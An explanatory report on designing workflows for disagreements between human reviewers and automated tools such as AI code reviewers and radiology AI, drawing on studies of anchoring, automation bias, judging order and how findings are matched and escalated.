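# Designing Workflows for Disagreement Between Human Reviewers and Automated Tools

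## What a disagreement workflow has to do

In many kinds of work, a person and a piece of software now examine the same thing, as when a programmer and an AI model review a code change or a radiologist and a detection program read a scan. Their judgements often differ, and a disagreement workflow is the procedure an organisation follows when they do. It specifies who looks first, what each side must show, who decides and what is recorded. Psychologists studied such disagreements in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and software teams now face them daily. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they were reviewing.

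In this report, the item is the thing under review, such as a code change, a scan or a vulnerability report. The reviewer is the human who judges the item, and the tool is the automated system that judges the same item. A finding is a specific claim that something is wrong with the item.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small conflict of this kind. A code change loaded a list of questions page by page. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI code reviewer, posted a comment marked critical, which said that the condition for loading the next page ignored the current page number, so the program would keep requesting pages forever. The comment asked for a guard on the requests and for handling of network errors. A developer replied that the server determines whether another page exists and that nothing loads unless it does, "So this is not a problem." The developer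 may well be right, but Lin and colleagues count the comment as a false positive based on the developer's word. The developer gave no test and did not address the missing error handling, which was a separate finding in the same comment.

### The steps, and the choice at each

A workflow for this case has seven steps: judge, compare, show evidence, answer, decide, escalate, record.

The workflow has to set whether reviewers judge an item before or after they see the tool's opinion. Seeing that opinion first pulls their own judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. To compare the results, someone has to decide what counts as one finding and which differences are worth pursuing. The CodeRabbit comment, for example, needs to be split in two before anyone can answer it properly. The organisation also has to decide how much evidence to require. It can accept a plausible explanation or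 ask for more, which in this case might mean running the code against a server that reports a further page.

The rules for answering set out how each side must respond to the other. They have to guard against silence and against capitulation, which means giving up a correct finding because the other side objected, without new evidence. When a decision is made, someone needs the authority to override, which means setting aside the other side's finding or clearance. If the disagreement remains unresolved, escalation passes it to a person with more authority, expertise or time. It may end in arbitration, a third judgement by a person, a panel or another model. Designers have to choose which disagreements are worth escalating.

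The record of disagreements determines what anyone can later learn from them. Lin and colleagues found that developers accepted 36.4% of CodeRabbit's comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest, but those shares cover only the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, out of 332,693. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues counted 37,512 of 53,086 AI review comments, about 71%, as useful because a person had marked the thread as resolved or written that the problem was fixed. The two results do not contradict each other, since the first study classified what developers wrote and the second relied mostly on whether they had marked threads as resolved. Neither establishes that the code got better. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes applying a suggested edit, closing a thread and establishing that someone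 has repaired the fault, but these outcomes cannot be told apart in a record that stores only "resolved".

A record should also include the reason for the disagreement. Lin and colleagues classified rejections, mostly with the help of a language model, and found that in 42% of them the developer did not dispute the tool's facts. The team had knowingly accepted a weakness, for instance in a prototype, or preferred another style, so more evidence about the code would not have settled the disagreement.

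### Four outcomes and three rates

With two judges and one item there are four possible outcomes.

| | Tool flags the item | Tool clears the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags the item** | Both flag | Reviewer-only finding |
| **Reviewer clears the item** | Tool-only finding | Double clear |

Only the tool-only and reviewer-only findings show up as disagreements. When the reviewer and the tool agree, they can still both be wrong, either by flagging a sound item or by missing a fault. In the top left cell, where both flag an item, they may have flagged it for different faults.

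The number of items in each cell depends partly on the judges' sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that a judge clears. The base rate, which is the share of all items that are faulty, is a property of the stream of work rather than of either judge, but it strongly affects how likely a flagged item is to be faulty.

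Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 items arrive and 1,000 of them are faulty, a base rate of 5%. The reviewer has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the tool has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Invented example | Reviewer | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged (of 1,000) | 800 | 850 |
| Faulty items missed | 200 | 150 |
| Sound items flagged (of 19,000) | 950 | 1,900 |
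| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 31% |

The tool catches more faults than the reviewer does, but more than two thirds of its flags are wrong because the base rate of faults is low. There are nineteen sound items for every faulty one, so flagging 10% of the sound items produces more flags than flagging 85% of the faulty ones. If half of the 20,000 items were faulty, 89% of the tool's flags would be right.

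The tool clears 17,250 items, and 99% of those clearances are correct. A reviewer who works with it for a month therefore sees that its findings are usually wrong and its clearances are almost always right.

Real tools can differ widely from these figures. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. After stricter tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 patches were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. At its high effort setting, the model accepted 25 of the wrong patches and rejected 2 of the correct ones, for a sensitivity of about 55% and a specificity of about 94%. The cases were hard by design, since all the patches had already passed a benchmark's tests.

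Shen and colleagues also calculated how the base rate of wrong patches affects the accuracy of such a reviewer's acceptances. If one patch in six is wrong, 91.2% of the patches it accepts are correct, compared with 83.3% without a reviewer. If half are wrong, 67.5% of the patches it accepts are correct.

Two cautions apply. First, two of the three authors work for a company whose product puts an AI review in front of every code submission. Second, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may never have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. If so, some of the model's misses were correct decisions. The reference answer used to score the judges can therefore be disputed too.

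### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A reviewer checking a tool's output can go wrong in two opposite ways. The first is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own check. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. In one such experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could err and that the other instruments were always accurate.

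On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Skitka calls these commission errors, and only one student made none. The aid was still worth having in this task, because students with it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Finding out how people and tools perform together on average would take wider measurement.

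Omission errors deserve particular attention because they produce no disagreement, so the rules for handling disagreements never apply. A reviewer who would have found a fault unaided stops looking because the tool is there, and what would have been a reviewer-only finding becomes a double clear. A commission error at least begins with a visible finding that somebody could challenge.

People can follow a machine's wrong advice without thinking too highly of the machine. The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed its wrong instructions. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors, and that the usual remedies of training and changed procedures do not address all of those causes.

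The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some saw only their own results, some saw both and some saw neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

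The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. In a second task, about airline passengers, the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Yet participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform them, although in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it in every study, while seeing a human err, usually by more, lowered their confidence in the human in only one.

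Participants had to bet on the model or on a human forecaster as a whole and could not check individual forecasts, whereas a code reviewer can open the file and check a finding. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This suggests, but does not prove, that reviewers should be able to narrow or correct a finding as well as accept or dismiss it.

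In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures misuse and disuse, terms that describe behavior without specifying its psychological cause. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which appears as monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. They found that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses.

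One system can lead to both problems, as the invented tool does. Most of its flags are wrong, so a busy reviewer has some reason to stop reading them and would then miss the faults that only the tool caught. The same reviewer also has some reason to stop checking where the tool found nothing, because nearly all its clearances are right. A general instruction to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would ease one problem and worsen the other.

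### What "a human has the final say" leaves open

Many organisations handle disagreement with a single rule that a human has the final say. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times. Such a rule covers one of the seven steps. It specifies who decides, but not what that person sees first, what evidence comes with a finding or whether a dismissal needs a reason.

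In the invented example, three reviewers can all comply with the rule that the reviewer has the final say and still get very different results. A reviewer who approves whatever the tool reports misses 150 faults and flags 1,900 sound items. A reviewer who keeps only their own findings misses 200 faults and flags 950 sound items. A reviewer who resolves every disagreement correctly misses only the faults that both they and the tool initially missed. That number would be 30 if their errors were independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 150, depending on how far the faults they miss overlap.

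Requiring the human to check does not help much either. In another experiment, Skitka put 144 students through a similar flight task, alone or in pairs. Some were free to verify the aid's instructions, some were ordered to verify them, and some were given both the order and an explanation of omission and commission errors. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The second crew member, the order to verify and the on-screen prompt made no significant difference to commission errors. The explanation reduced them from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. None of the measures reduced omission errors. Professionals with hours to spend on an item might do better than students at a simple simulator, but a workflow should not rely on a second person's check without evidence that it works.

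Many reviewers don't have hours to spend. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of developers who answered the question said they had checked whether AI comments were valid, which is encouraging, though self-reported. But 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review."

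Fairness to the reviewer also matters. The Straits Times column uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of items a day, with the tool's verdict already on the screen and no time to test it, has the final say mainly in the sense of taking the blame for mistakes. Whatever human oversight the law requires, the organisation still has to decide what the reviewer sees, in what order, with what evidence and with how much time.

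## Who judges first, and what each side may see

A reviewer and a tool can examine the same item in four ways. The tool can judge first, so that the reviewer starts from its findings. The reviewer can look at the item and the tool's output together before forming a judgement. The reviewer can write down a judgement, then see the tool's output and revise. Or each can judge without the other's answer until someone compares the two.

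| Order | What the reviewer does | Cost in time | Risk of anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first and visible | Confirms, removes or adds to the tool's findings | One human pass, which is shorter only if the reviewer checks less | High, because the tool's answer is the starting point |
| Both at once | Judges the item with the tool's output beside it | One human pass | High, though lower for findings that the reviewer examines closely anyway |
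| Reviewer commits, then sees the tool | Records a judgement, then looks again where the tool differs | One human pass and a second look at the differences | Low for the recorded judgement, but the reviewer may then cling to it |
| Both blind until comparison | Judges alone and leaves the differences for a later step | One full human pass, plus the work of comparing and settling | None between the two judgements |

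A bot that comments on a code change as soon as it arrives puts the reviewer in the top row, even if nobody chose that order.

### The same scans in two orders

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two of these orders in an early experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI model gave a likelihood for every finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before they could open the AI's output, and could then revise their diagnosis.

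Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the group that committed first. With so few radiologists, that gap is weak evidence (p = 0.07). The findings close to the 60% line are stronger evidence, because a finding the AI rated at 58% should look much like one it rated at 62%, but only the second was flagged. Radiologists who saw the flags at once reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. In the commit-first group, the shares were 25% and 40%, a much smaller jump.

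The flags shifted radiologists towards the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. On findings where experts rarely disagree, radiologists who saw the output at once were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. The commit-first group was right 94% and 66% of the time, respectively. For findings that threatened the animal's life, the two groups reported nearly the same share of flagged findings, perhaps because radiologists examine those carefully anyway.

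Committing first took no measurable extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image. But the commit-first group hardly used the AI, so they avoided some of its errors and also missed most of its help. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and they rated the AI's help as useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. The accuracy figures (94% for the AI, 90% for this group) imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of these disagreements, at least by the majority vote of radiologists that served as the reference answer.

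### Judging with the tool's answer in view

Reviewers who see a tool's answers tend to shift toward its balance of missed cases and false alarms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three Swedish radiologists judge mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each case separately, and two of the three then discussed any case that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with an AI's scores and markings on the screen. The AI alone flagged sparingly, with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. When the radiologists could see its output, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

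With the AI, the three readers made more correct decisions, 610 instead of 562, but found 23 fewer cancers. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without it and missed 39 that they had found without it. That trade-off might be acceptable in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer and false alarms pile up, but nobody had chosen it. It resulted from the threshold at which the AI flagged a case. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, though practice may explain part of this, because the session with AI always came second. Two of the three readers also co-wrote the study.

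In the invented example, anchoring would shift the reviewer's decisions in the opposite direction. The tool is more sensitive than the reviewer and flags twice as many sound items, so an anchored reviewer would probably catch a few more faults and raise more false alarms.

Visible suggestions can do a different kind of harm when the reviewer's answers will later serve as the reference answer, because they can pull those answers toward the tool's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. In the main set of excerpts, unaided workers' labels overlapped by 40% with those of the AI model GPT-4. When workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the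 overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. The suggestions saved no time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted workers also had to answer a question about the suggestions' quality.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

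In a repeat of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, the model scored 0.44 against the unaided labels and, like GPT-4, 0.79 once workers had seen its suggestions. Yet the two models' labels scored only 0.62 against each other, so each model drew the workers towards its own answers. The workers are therefore unlikely to have changed their labels only because GPT-4 pointed out themes they had overlooked. An organisation that builds an answer key this way will tend to favour whichever model supplied the suggestions. Experts on a factual question may be less swayed, since these labels were matters of interpretation and the workers were not specialists.

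Adding more reviewers does not remove a tool's influence if they all see the same suggestion. When workers labeled without help, the labels that all five chose overlapped with GPT-4's by only 8%. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, the overlap was 38%. Anyone who counted the five workers who saw the highlights as five separate opinions would have been far too confident in the result.

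### Alerts that wait for the reviewer

Software can also withhold its findings until the reviewer has judged and then show only those that conflict with the judgement. Twelve sites in Germany's breast screening programme have used an alert that works this way, called a safety net. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers its use from July 2021 to February 2023. In the programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Each radiologist could choose to work in a viewer with AI support. If a radiologist using the viewer called a case normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist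 had to accept or reject the alert.

At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 women.

| Safety net in the German programme | Women |
|---|---|
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed after an accepted alert | 204 |

About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers make up 12% of the 1,679 found in this group. Some would have been found anyway, because the other radiologist could have flagged the same case. The count leaves out any cancers among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

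After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women with it. The radiologists chose case by case whether to use the viewer, so this was not a randomised trial. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the viewer.

The German viewer withholds suspicious findings at first, but it shows "normal" labels in the worklist before the radiologist opens the examination. It labelled 59% of these examinations "normal". Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those, compared with 30 seconds on unlabelled cases and 99 seconds on cases in the safety net. Easy cases take less time with or without a label, but seeing the label first also risks the omission errors that Skitka's students made. Radiologists still sent 8,032 cases labelled "normal" to the consensus conference, and 20 of those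 women had cancer.

An alert like this depends on a strict threshold. The German software rated 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious. The tool in the invented example flags nearly 14% of items, most of them wrongly. If every flag that conflicted with the reviewer's judgement set off an alert, reviewers would probably learn to dismiss the alerts.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has approved a similar order for Paige Prostate, a program that looks for cancer in scanned prostate biopsies. Under the FDA's classification letter, the program's output comes after the pathologist's "initial diagnostic review". In the agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the pathologist examines the whole slide and settles on a diagnosis before opening the output. If the pathologist has not diagnosed cancer and the program finds a suspicious region, the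 pathologist is prompted to look at that region again.

The summary describes pathologists recording their unaided reading in the clinical trial, but it does not describe this as a requirement in routine use. The federal rule for such products, the eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, does not require it either. The rule does require makers to label the product as an aid and to test how users perform with and without it. Without a recorded first reading, a pathologist can change the diagnosis after seeing the mark, and nobody can tell afterwards.

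In the trial, 16 pathologists judged 527 slides, first without the program and then immediately with it. Their average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, and their specificity barely changed. The benefit to patients is probably smaller, since a diagnosis is usually based on several biopsies. The FDA noted that the trial did not test the effect on final diagnoses.

These pathologists were much more willing to revise their diagnoses than the veterinary radiologists. Of 171 slides with cancer, they called an average of 18 cancer-free when unaided. After seeing the program's output, they changed about 13 of those 18 to "cancer" or "defer" (meaning they wanted more information). The German radiologists accepted nearly half of their alerts, while the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' commit-first group revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI differed.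 These three figures have different denominators, so they support only a broad contrast.

The design of the second look may partly explain that contrast. Paige Prostate marks a single spot on the slide, and the German alert marks a region and requires a reply. The veterinary radiologists had to scan a list of 33 findings for flags and could move on without responding to any flag. A reviewer who has already committed to an answer probably needs to be shown a specific place to look and required to respond.

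### Telling the reviewer who judged first

When reviewers see an earlier judgement, the organisation must choose whether to tell them where it came from. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI program, Breast-SlimView, served as first readers and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists, the second readers, each reviewed all 220 cases with a first reader's boxes on the screen and could confirm, dismiss or add to them.

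For each case, one random assignment determined whether the boxes came from the AI or a radiologist, and another determined whether the second reader knew the source. Beforehand, the second readers practised on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes.

| Strasbourg study | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first reader alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
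| Accuracy after the second reading | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity after the second reading | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity after the second reading | 79.5% | 83.6% |

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first, but second readers handled the AI's mistakes better than their colleagues' mistakes. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15).

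Both results can hold because the AI initially made many more mistakes than the radiologists. Most were false alarms, since its specificity was 71.5% against the radiologists' 84.5%. The second readers corrected a larger share of the AI's mistakes than of the radiologists', but the AI's results still contained more mistakes afterward. The second reading raised the AI's accuracy by almost seven percentage points and the radiologists' by half a point.

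It is less clear that suspicion of the AI caused the better correction. The statistical model adjusts for whether the first reading was right, but not for how easy a mistake was to see. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of its false alarms over benign masses. If the AI tended to make mistakes that any radiologist would spot, second readers would correct more of them without being any more suspicious.

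Disclosure of the first reader's identity was random, so it gives a cleaner comparison. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). These figures look like shares of all readings rather than of errors, because in the study's table of outcomes, which counts each breast separately, second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors (48%).

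They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases they did not know that the boxes came from the AI, so open distrust of AI cannot fully explain the dismissals. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the number of false alarms, or boxes of the wrong size, may have drawn attention away from small tumours.

Schroeder and colleagues varied disclosure too. Some of their online workers saw the heading "Suggested tags from AI" and others saw only "Suggested tags", and both groups adopted the suggestions at similarly high rates. The Strasbourg radiologists knew how their AI tended to fail, whereas the AI heading told workers only where the tags came from. Disclosure may help mainly when reviewers know how the tool tends to fail, though neither experiment tested this.

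The Strasbourg result also comes from one hospital, with one AI threshold and a much higher cancer rate than in normal screening. When the results are reweighted to a realistic cancer rate, the AI-first arrangement would recall 208 of every 1,000 women and the radiologist-first arrangement 168, compared with about 40 in the German programme. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI. The comparison between disclosure and concealment is more likely to apply to ordinary work than the rates themselves.

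### What lost independence costs

A second judge is useful to the extent that it catches what the other misses. Let *s*₁ be the reviewer's sensitivity and *s*₂ the tool's. On a faulty item, the reviewer's chance of missing the fault is 1 − *s*₁ and the tool's is 1 − *s*₂. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is the product of the two. If they are not, the formula needs another term:

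P(both miss) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *r*√(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)*s*₂(1 − *s*₂))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two judges' misses. It is zero if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss, and it rises as they miss more of the same faults. A miss is a yes-or-no event with a standard deviation of √(*s*(1 − *s*)), so the square root in the formula is the product of the two standard deviations. Multiplying it by *r* gives the covariance, which is how much the chance of a joint miss exceeds the product of the judges' separate chances of missing.

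In the invented example, the two sides have sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.85. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the faulty items, or 30 of the 1,000. If their misses have a correlation *r* of 0.3, the extra term is *r* × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85), which is about 0.3 × 0.143 = 0.043. The total is then 0.073, or 73 items.

| Correlation *r* | Faults that both miss | Faults that at least one flags | Faults that only one flags |
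|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 970 | 290 |
| 0.3 | 73 | 927 | 204 |
| 0.6 | 116 | 884 | 118 |
| 0.84 (the maximum) | 150 | 850 | 50 |

Neither judge becomes less sensitive anywhere in this table, but when *r* is at its maximum, the reviewer catches no faults that the tool misses. An organisation may not notice the problem, because disagreements over real faults (right-hand column) fall from 290 to 204 as *r* rises from 0 to 0.3. A manager who tracks agreement would see it improve while the number of faults that both judges miss more than doubles.

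The Strasbourg counts suggest that readers' errors can be highly correlated in real work. Across 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first readers missed 52 and the second readers 45. If these misses were independent, both readers would have missed the same cancer about 6 times, but they did so 32 times, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.61. Part of this correlation arises because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. The second reader may also look less closely where the first has drawn no box, and changing the order of judgement can remove only this cause.

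If neither judge sees the other's verdict until both have decided, neither can influence the other, but this creates more work afterwards. In the German programme's ordinary double reading, about 111 of every 1,000 women's mammograms go to a consensus conference, and only about 38 of every 1,000 women are recalled. Sossavi and colleagues cite a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced one of two independent radiologists. The programme detected as many cancers as before, but the number of cases needing arbitration rose by 38%. The reviewer's opinion also has to be hidden from the tool, because a language model that receives it may simply agree with it.

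A reviewer who commits to a judgement in writing before seeing the tool's output is as independent at that point as a blind reviewer. However, the same reviewer then settles any disagreement with the tool, and has a stake in the answer already given. A team that cannot pay for a separate person to settle disagreements can still use the written commitment to keep the reviewer's own findings on record. In code review, this could mean hiding the bot's comments until the reviewer has submitted their own.

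## Comparing findings and sorting the disagreements

Comparing the reviewer's findings with the tool's requires a rule for deciding when two findings are the same. It also requires some idea of why the remaining findings differ, because a misread line of code and a dispute over coding style need different responses.

### When two findings are the same

Two findings match if they report the same fault at the same place in the item. Location alone is not enough, since one line of code can contain two faults. Wording is a poor guide too, because a person and a model often describe the same fault in different words.

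Severity belongs in its own field. If the reviewer rates a fault as minor and the tool rates it as critical, both have found the fault and differ only on its severity. Counting these as two unmatched findings would suggest that each side had missed something.

Researchers who score AI code reviewers have had to write down rules for matching findings. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts a model's finding as a match if it names the right file, falls within five lines of a known fault and has a compatible type, so that "bug" can match "logic". Fixed rules of this kind settle about 70% of cases. When the file is right but the line or the type is not, another AI model decides, and it can award a partial match worth half a point. That score is fine for ranking models, but a team that has to act on a finding also needs to know whether the mismatch was in the line or the type.

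*SWE-PRBench* (2026) allows each human comment to match only one comment from the tool, so repeating a point does not improve the tool's score. It classes an unmatched tool comment as "plausible" if it is factually correct but no human raised it, and as "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code that the model was not shown. Only fabricated comments count as errors, since human reviewers do not list every fault. A workflow needs the same distinction for findings that only the tool raised.

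AI models can do the matching, but not perfectly. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compared model judges with human annotators using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73 when the models decided whether a comment identified a known defect, but only 0.55 to 0.58 when they rated a comment's overall quality. The narrower question evidently works better, but a person should still check a sample of the matches, because a false match hides a disagreement.

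### Software that pairs the findings

Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues (2026), in *QuanReview*, describe a program that compares human and model annotations of the same text. They used it on humanitarian documents in which annotators had marked each number with its unit, any modifier such as "at least", and the type of event it described. The human annotations contained 4,457 such records, and GPT-4.1 produced a second set. The program pairs records that cover overlapping characters in the text, then compares each pair field by field.

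It then shows reviewers one conflict at a time, with both versions highlighted in the source text. It labels them only "Annotation 1" and "Annotation 2" and randomises their left-right order, which makes it harder to favour the human version out of habit. The reviewer can accept either version, combine fields from both, or flag the pair for a fresh annotation.

Eight reviewers worked through 3,131 conflicts. They combined the human and model versions in 83% of the outcomes they settled, accepted the human version unchanged in 17%, and accepted the model's in less than 1%. If they had been able to choose only one side as right, they would have had to give a wrong answer most of the time. Reviewers would have less room to combine versions of a finding with a single field, but many review comments contain more than one claim.

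The program kept 434 records that only the human annotators had made, but held back 287 that only the model had made until someone could annotate the text again. That rule may suit a carefully built dataset, but a review team that used it would accept every reviewer-only finding unchecked.

Five of the reviewers also judged the same ten documents. They agreed fairly well on quantities (kappa 0.69), poorly on event types (0.23), and no more than chance would predict on which pairs to flag as too hard to settle (−0.01). If a workflow relies on reviewers to report hard cases, which cases get reported will therefore depend heavily on who is reviewing.

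### Why the two sides differ

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. The poor agreement on event types suggests a problem with the categories, since several people had trouble telling the same types apart. Correcting annotations one at a time would not fix that.

| Cause | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The reviewer skips a file, or the tool misreads a line | A correction |
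| Missing information | The tool cannot see that the server decides whether another page exists | More context, then a second look |
| Unclear rule | Annotators cannot tell which event type a number belongs to | A change to the rule |
| Different standards | A patch passes its tests, but a maintainer finds it badly written | A decision on which standard applies to this kind of work |
| Difference of values | One judge puts free expression first and another puts protection from harm first | A policy decision by someone with the authority to make it |

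Checking the causes in this order makes sense because the early ones are easy to rule out. Pointing out a slip usually resolves it, and a gap in information closes once both sides have the same facts. If the disagreement remains, the team can ask other people to apply the same rule. If they also disagree, the rule is probably unclear. If each of them can state a clear rule but the rules differ, someone has to choose which rule to use.

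#### Different standards: tests and maintainers

Automated test results and human maintainers' decisions can differ on the same code without either being wrong. In a March 2026 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source Python projects review 296 patches written by AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

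That estimate allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore measured the models against 68% rather than 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Some of the rejections reflect different standards. The tests check whether the code behaves as the issue requires, while a maintainer also considers whether the code follows the project's conventions and will be easy to maintain. But maintainers rejected other patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code. The tests had missed these faults, so these cases call for better tests, not a decision about standards. METR could tell the two kinds of rejection apart because it asked for the main reason for each one.

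The study probably overstates the disagreement a team would face in practice. The models had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use, so missing information may explain some of their rejections.

#### Differences of values: content moderation

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) looked for conflicts of values by comparing judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. The judges were five copies of one AI model, each given different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each judge decided whether to keep or remove an online comment and wrote a justification. The researchers then used software to measure how similar the justifications were, and counted the judges as agreeing if at least four gave the same verdict.

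The 1,000 comments came from a dataset that also records how much human annotators disagreed about each one, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pattern among the model's copies | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different reasons, same verdict | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar reasons, same verdict | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different reasons, different verdicts | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar reasons, different verdicts | 127 | 0.81 |

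When copies give similar reasons but reach different verdicts, they may be weighing the same considerations differently. More facts would not settle that kind of disagreement, so Wawer and Chudziak propose comments that produce it as candidates for human review. When the reasons differ, the cause is more likely to be missing context or a misreading. The method had an F1 score of 0.59 for identifying the comments that most divided human annotators, compared with 0.51 for a method that measured only how much the justifications differed.

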